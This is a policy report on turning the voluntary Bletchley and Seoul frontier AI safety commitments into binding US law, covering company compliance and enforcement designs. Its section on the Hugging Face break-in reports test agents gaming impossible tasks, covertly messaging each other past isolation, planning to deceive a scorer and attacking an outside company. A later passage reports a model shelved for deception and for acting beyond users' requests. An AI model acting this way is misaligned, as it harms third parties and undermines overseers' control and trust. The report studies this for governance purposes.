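# Would US federal legislation make the Bletchley and Seoul frontier AI safety commitments binding?

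## What was promised at Bletchley and Seoul?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about the severe risks of artificial intelligence. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more had joined by February 2025. The British government had held the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries and the European Union issued a declaration on AI safety, and a smaller group of governments and companies announced a plan to test new models together. None of these documents is law. More than half of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments have their headquarters in the United States, so Congress is the obvious legislature to turn the promises into legal duties.

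### Frontier models, safety frameworks and risk thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, as preserved by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents). Under that definition, a model drops out of the category as better ones appear. Legislators often prefer a fixed threshold, such as a set amount of computing power used in training.

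A safety framework is a document stating which severe risks a company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts twelve published frameworks. The dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

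The central part of a framework is the risk threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the company must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's framework, as METR excerpted it, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it could give a novice, someone with only basic relevant training, meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed. OpenAI then holds back release until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and at that level OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. Meta instead considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. Because companies define thresholds differently, two of them could get the same test results for the same model and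 disagree about whether it had crossed one.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

The American forerunner of these promises predates the Bletchley summit. On 21 July 2023, President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House. The administration's fact sheet, which AGORA archives as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), records their agreement to eight commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House announcement *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

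The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the promises in detail. The companies promised to "red-team" their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, with attention to biological and cyber risks and to whether a model could copy itself. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and to give outsiders a way to report flaws. The other promises covered labels for AI-generated images and sound, public reports on what each model can and cannot do, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4.

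The list specifies no risk thresholds and no circumstances in which a company would withhold a model. The Biden administration presented it as a stopgap, "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed another voluntary accord.

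### Two separate agreements at Bletchley

People often speak of "the Bletchley commitments" as if there had been one document. There were two, with different parties.

Only states made the Bletchley commitments, which are set out in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. China and the United States both took part, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The governments acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through either misuse or loss of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies in their own countries, while recognising that national approaches might differ. They said that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility"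 for safety, but only "encourage" them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The declaration sets no deadline and requires no specific measure of any country, so it would be hard to accuse a state that did nothing further of breaking its word.

The second document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), brings in the companies. Britain issued this statement as chair on the summit's last day. It covers the EU and ten countries, not including China, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The participants agreed that new models need testing for dangerous capabilities both before and after release, and that governments have a role in ensuring that outsiders do some of the testing. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in the UK government's press release, *World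 leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, that until then only the companies building new models had tested them, and that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework".

The wording of the testing statement is weaker than Sunak's summary. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaboration. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, and "will plan to" work towards shared standards. No company promised in the statement to hand over a model by a given date, or to delay a release if a government tester found something alarming. The summit did produce an institution to do the testing, Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, welcomed it as a partner for a US AI Safety Institute. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in the same press release that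 voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

### The Seoul commitments, paragraph by paragraph

In the Seoul text six months later, the companies repeated the eight White House promises, in the same order and almost the same words, and added eight numbered paragraphs about severe risks.

Under Paragraph I, the companies will assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what a model can do, where people will use it, how well its safeguards work and, again "as appropriate", outside evaluations. Those evaluations might come from independent evaluators or from a company's home government, which the signatories define as the government of the country where it has its headquarters.

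Under Paragraph II, each company will set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and will monitor how close its models are to them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk, and take input from trusted actors, including home governments. Companies may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, provided that it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them.

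Under paragraph III, a company explains how it will keep risks within its thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by securing its weights. Under paragraph IV, the most demanding, it must describe in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and it will continue to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. "In the extreme", the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. Because this commitment covers development as well as deployment, it would in principle require a company to halt work even on a model it never meant to sell.

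The remaining commitments cover maintenance and transparency. In paragraph V, the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out the earlier commitments and to take account of emerging best practice. In paragraph VI, they promise to follow paragraphs I to V and to assign the staff and resources for it. In paragraph VII, they promise to be transparent with the public, except about details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share those details with trusted actors, such as their home governments. In paragraph VIII, they agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and in checking whether they follow their own frameworks, so a company could comply by disclosing that no outsiders take part.

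The companies promised to publish all of this in a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

The UK government named the sixteen original signatories in its press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that the four later signatories appeared on the official list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

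| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | On the list from February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

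For eleven of the twenty signatories, the "home government" is the US government. The signatories gave home governments a role in evaluating models, setting thresholds and receiving confidential details, but no power to require any of this.

### Why no court or regulator can enforce the text

In the opening lines of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories call their promises "voluntary commitments", and nothing later in the text qualifies the word "voluntary". There is no penalty for a breach, no procedure for complaints, and no right for inspectors to enter premises or see documents. The British and Korean governments announced that the companies had agreed but did not sign a contract with them, and the UK government files the document under "guidance" on its website.

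Even a regulator with power to enforce the text as it stands would have trouble proving a breach. The duty to stop depends on a threshold that each company sets for itself, and the signatories do not say how many deaths or how much damage would make a risk severe. The company also judges whether the remaining risk is below its threshold, since paragraph IV lets it proceed if it "assess[es]" that this is so. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. The companies' approaches "may evolve", in which case they owe the public an update with reasons. A company that found its threshold inconvenient could therefore raise it, publish an explanation, and argue that it had kept its word. A few of the promises are firmer, because anyone can check whether a company published a framework by February 2025 and whether the framework contains a threshold.

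American consumer law offers a partial way to enforce voluntary commitments. A July 2023 law-firm commentary, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"*, pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that break public promises to consumers. The FTC has done so with firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes, and the states have nearly identical powers. The argument concerned the White House commitments, but it applies about as well to a public pledge made in Seoul. However, the FTC would have to show that a company's statement was misleading, which is hard when the promise is vague, and a company that openly withdraws a promise is no longer misleading anyone about the future. The commentary did not offer the FTC's powers as a substitute for legislation.

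Several people who welcomed the Seoul commitments expected law to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summits' scientific report on AI risk, said in the UK government's announcement that the pledge "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, thought it would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations at Seoul also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. This might have helped, because the companies would have had one set of thresholds in common instead of twenty private ones.

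### Paris, New Delhi and the 2027 G20

The later summits did not make the promises binding. At Paris in February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A British spokesperson complained of too little practical clarity on global governance. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the meeting against "excessive regulation", the German broadcaster DW (2025) reported. The United States endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, along with China and 84 other countries. That declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). India had shifted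 the emphasis from frontier risks to economic development and inclusion, The Week reported in *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The new company pledges announced there, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, were also voluntary, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

Britain wants to bring safety back to the centre when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four aims: humans should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should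 be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham's government has put this agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home. Britain, which convened the first summit, therefore has no immediate plan to make the promises binding through its own law.

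## Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Companies have kept their voluntary commitments unevenly. Most large American developers have published a safety framework, and in 2026 OpenAI withheld a model on safety grounds. But eight of the twenty Seoul signatories still had no framework in late 2025, and some companies have loosened their frameworks. No public body is responsible for checking compliance, so the evidence comes from researchers who score what companies publish and, for 2026, from a few episodes in which a developer had to apply its own rules or report on itself.

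### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point only if its public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required. A zero can therefore mean that the company did not meet the requirement or just did not disclose that it had. Two researchers scored every case separately, agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

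The average score was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which is too high if eleven companies scored zero and none met more than two of the three indicators.) The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

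All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which they have good commercial reasons to advertise. They scored 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of them passed by default because they make no models that produce either.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The seven companies that signed first also scored much higher than the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were a better fit for the first group's existing business. If so, a high score is weak evidence that the promises changed the companies' behavior.

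### Which Seoul signatories published a framework

In March 2025, a month after the deadline for publishing a safety framework, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's framework was still a draft.

Nine months later the number was the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the total at eight, which would add IBM and Samsung. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

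The companies that missed the deadline risked little beyond bad publicity. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced days after the summit that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully met the pledge. It named Mistral, which had no framework, as well as Meta and xAI, which each had one.

### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The study replaces SaferAI's 2024 ratings, which also counted other company documents.

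The scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The benchmark deliberately sets a higher standard than the companies promised to meet, so the scores don't measure compliance with the Seoul text. But a company that matched the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The table shows these results beside the White House scores. A dash means the study did not cover the company. The two columns measure different things, so only comparisons within a column make sense.

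| Company | White House promises, Wang and colleagues | Safety framework, Stelling and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| IBM | 53% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Salesforce | 50% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | – |
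| Apple | 13% | – |
| G42 | – | 24% |
| xAI | – | 16% |
| Magic | – | 11% |
| Naver | – | 10% |

The frameworks were weakest on analysing and evaluating risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, although setting such limits is central to the Seoul pledge. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. No company committed to a process for finding kinds of danger not already on its list. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and it is often unclear who could veto a decision to continue.

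These scores cover only the frameworks as written, and a company can write a good framework and ignore it. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which it ranked third. Other ratings, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, also cover research and reports on individual models. They rank Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI ranks Meta higher.

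### Promises that companies loosened

xAI has made the clearest retreat from its commitments. Its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 had none. Grok 4, which xAI released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability, according to Stelling and colleagues.

OpenAI made a firm promise conditional in April 2025, when it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported that the same revision no longer required OpenAI to test whether its models could spread disinformation.

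The Seoul signatories made no exception for competition, though the clause about rivals has some justification, since one company's restraint achieves less once an equally dangerous system is on the market. If several companies adopt such clauses, the least careful developer could free all the others from their promises by releasing a dangerous system. A law that applied to every developer would remove much of the excuse for these clauses, at least within the United States.

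Anthropic released a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that by August the company had also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising a policy does not breach the Seoul commitments, which allow it. Anthropic lists its changes, but Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company does not, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible update from a weaker promise.

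### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. The fullest outside account of the break-in is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but those looking for ways to cheat discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

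The agents soon worked out how to generate the hidden data without exploiting the flaw. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the data, so they set out to deceive it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

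OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work and had not covered every run in which models used tools. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that keeping close track of agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

OpenAI may not have broken its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development only for models at the "Critical" level. The company had not yet placed any model at that level. The harm came from internal testing, which the framework covered in little detail. OpenAI concluded in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". A law that only required companies to follow their own frameworks might have left the same gap.

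OpenAI did let outsiders investigate. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand full transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. When they complained of gaps in what they had received, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data.

OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's planned remedies. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR says nothing important was withheld beyond what the report describes. METR stands by its findings but admits it worried that the investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected judgement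 calls in drafting and redaction. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing future access.

### OpenAI holds back two models

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. That finding and the break-in gave it reason to slow down. In its August statement, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

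The pause resembles what the Seoul signatories promised to do when a model nears a threshold, but it was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. GPT-6 Astra went on sale that month. No outside authority had to agree that the safeguards were sufficient. Under the framework, an internal group advises on whether they are, and OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

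On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

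This is probably the best evidence so far that a developer will enforce its own standards at some commercial cost. That cost was limited, though, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep its safety promise, since a model that deceives its users is a poor product. OpenAI both set the standard and decided that the model had failed to meet it.

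Another company might not have paused as OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. Anthropic may well have been right about its own models, but nobody outside the company had the power to overrule it if it was wrong.

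### Anthropic's report on itself

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the catastrophic risks from its models and asks outsiders to review parts of them. In May 2026 METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no".

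In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that catch dangerous requests, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, credited the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* with revealing alarming facts it could have withheld.

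Anthropic was less forthcoming about how far AI was speeding up its own research, a sensitive subject because its safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for such acceleration. In its public report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was compatible with that number but more reassuring than the private report.

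In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed. Federal law penalises misleading claims in such filings.

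The review worked in that outsiders found a weak point in Anthropic's account of itself and told the public. But they could do this only because Anthropic gave them access, and their findings came almost three months after the report. Readers also cannot check much of the reasoning. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of an October review of a different section, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that it neither did so nor redacted anything.

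### Did the promises change what companies do?

On a favourable reading, companies have kept their commitments. No company had a safety framework when the White House obtained its first promises in July 2023, and twelve had one by March 2025. Outside scrutiny has also spread. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company, with agreed procedures for disputes and publication. Voluntary arrangements also let companies test methods before legislators had to choose between them.

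It is hard to say how much of this the promises caused. Several companies began publishing frameworks before Seoul, and Wang and colleagues note that public information does not show what companies would have done without the promises. Companies' conduct in 2026 is also hard to attribute to voluntary promises, because the European Union and California had by then attached legal duties to frameworks.

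The less favourable reading is that companies keep their promises until doing so becomes expensive. The White House scores fit this fairly well, since companies did best at describing their products and worst at documenting security and paying outsiders to find faults. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all the risky runs only after the break-in, and its clause about rivals allows weaker safeguards when competition is fiercest.

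The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra and the August pause are exceptions. Companies will sometimes give up time and money when their own staff think a model is dangerous. But the voluntary system cannot force a company to act if it judges the danger to be small, nor can it force the eight signatories that published no framework. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst of them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* goes further and asks for legislation. It cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger standards across the industry and urges governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

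## What would make a safety commitment legally binding?

A safety commitment is legally binding when a public authority or a court can enforce it against a company that would rather not keep it. Five questions help to judge how close a law or bill comes to that:

1. Which companies does it cover?
2. What must those companies do, or not do?
3. How would an authority learn of a breach?
4. What would a breach cost the company?
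5. Can the company rewrite the standard that applies to it?

If a law leaves any of the first four questions unanswered, a company can ignore it without consequence. Even a law that answers all four well may still have little effect if the company can change the standard whenever it likes.

### Why each question is hard to answer

A company needs to know that a rule covers it before it has to comply. But capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so it makes little sense to base duties that start before training on the model's eventual capabilities. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), an article on regulating frontier AI, describes the most popular solution, which is to count the computing operations used in training. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had one of 10²⁶. The count serves as a first filter because computing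 power is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk.

The required act must be specific enough for a court to tell whether the company performed it. Many safety frameworks already use a suitable form for their risk thresholds, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", but both the threshold and the response it triggers need careful wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required at a high level of cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that kind of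 independence and relied on proxies.

Authorities often depend on companies to report their own failures. California already had a reporting law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The reporting duty covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Authorities can also learn about failures from inspectors, auditors and protected whistleblowers.

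The penalty for breaking the rule has to outweigh the reward. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a warning by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett that pausing development is so expensive that companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially. A company may treat a modest fine as a cost of releasing a model, but it cannot treat an order to stop that way.

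The fifth question matters because frontier developers write and revise their own commitments and do not have to justify their safety decisions in any forum, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out.

### An example: the threshold that moved

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to halt work on any model that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. On 20 February, tests show that its new model can do this, but staff keep preparing it for release. On 1 March the company raises the threshold so that only help to trained biologists counts. It releases the model on 8 March, and nobody has yet been harmed.

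This example is invented, but companies have retreated from similar promises. In its February 2026 revision, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were also weakening or abandoning promises to pause.

Without a new law, the FTC or a state attorney general could still act if the developer had misled consumers. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement confirming that its rules on deception cover AI products, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The FTC looks at the overall impression a company gives, so a developer that kept advertising its old promise after 1 March would risk enforcement. A developer that clearly announced the change would probably be safe.

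### Publishing a framework and following it

The weakest design is a duty to publish a safety framework. Its main advantage is that legislators need not know which safety methods work best. Anthropic, which wants a federal transparency law, favours public visibility "without trying to lock in specific technical approaches". The main objection is that a company can publish a standard and then ignore it. In the example, an authority could act only if the developer published its framework late or not at all, and the likely remedy would be a fine. The developer might even keep the change of threshold secret for a while. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, gives large developers 30 days to publish a material change and their reasons for it. With that deadline, the developer could wait until 31 March, more than three weeks after the release.

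A duty to follow its published framework gives a company's own promises legal force. This is a form of management-based regulation, in which firms plan how to control their own risks and regulators oversee them. Coglianese and Crum (2025) defend this approach for AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* because they consider AI too varied and fast-changing for fixed rules.

However, such a duty discourages precision, because once a broken promise can lead to a penalty, a company's lawyers have good reason to remove specific commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that loose language may be appropriate in a framework meant to help a company learn, but outsiders need specific commitments to hold it responsible.

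A company may also be able to choose which of its promises become enforceable. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If a developer put its promise to halt only in a voluntary policy, an attorney general would have a harder time enforcing it.

Under a duty to follow the framework, the developer in the example was in breach from 20 February, when it should have halted, until 1 March. An attorney general could seek a penalty for those nine days. The developer was complying again from 1 March, so the release was lawful. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that California's law sets a similarly low bar: a company picks its own safety plan, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

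Legislators could close this gap by applying a looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the change. They could also impose a waiting period, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, has something close to one. Companies that sign the code must confirm their framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but the code does not clearly apply this deadline to later updates. Signatories must explain each update in a changelog and show it to the EU's AI Office within five business days. In the example, that deadline could fall as late as the day of release.

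### Bringing in an outside auditor

An audit gives an outsider access to evidence that the public never sees. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. They argue for compliance reviews because employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior managers. A developer may also feel less pressure to rush if it knows that its rivals are keeping their promises.

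The main objections to audits are security, cost and false reassurance. Reviewers may see commercial secrets and weaknesses in a company's defences. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Smaller developers may not be able to afford a review, and a reviewer who misses a problem can give everyone a false sense of security.

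In the example, a yearly compliance review should find the nine days of breach, though perhaps months after the release. The reviewer would then judge the company against the new threshold. An adequacy review would be more useful, because the reviewer could ask whether the company had a scientific reason to raise the threshold just after its model crossed it.

Neither reviewer could delay the release unless the law attached consequences to their findings. Homewood and colleagues consider having a company delay certain actions until it complies in key areas. A legislature could require both this delay and an adequacy review whenever a company loosens a threshold. The developer would then have needed a favourable report before 8 March.

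### A general duty of care

A duty of care requires developers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Courts decide what is reasonable, so a company cannot lower the standard by editing its own safety framework. American negligence law already imposes a version of this duty. Lawfare explains that developers may have to pay damages if their negligence causes physical harm or property damage. If a developer also violated a statute meant to prevent that kind of harm, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. A narrow statutory duty can therefore make a later lawsuit much easier to win.

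The old threshold would be important evidence in such a lawsuit. Plaintiffs may cite a company's internal policies and public statements to show how much care it should have taken, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. If someone used the model to make a weapon, the victims' lawyers could show that the developer had considered this level of risk unacceptable until nine days after the test.

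But the usual remedy would be money, paid after the attack. *From Principles to Rules* warns that the costs of an accident could exceed what a developer can pay. A statute could let an attorney general seek a court order before anyone was hurt. The attorney general would still have to learn of the test result and persuade a judge within the 16 days between the test and the release, probably with little precedent to rely on.

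The flexibility of a duty of care is also its main weakness. The newsletter fathomai objects that courts settle the appropriate standard only in retrospect, which gives developers little guidance beforehand. The ALI Adviser's summary of an article on tort law and frontier AI points out that liability can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. The developer in the example might have had a stronger legal position if it had never run the test.

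### Standards set by government

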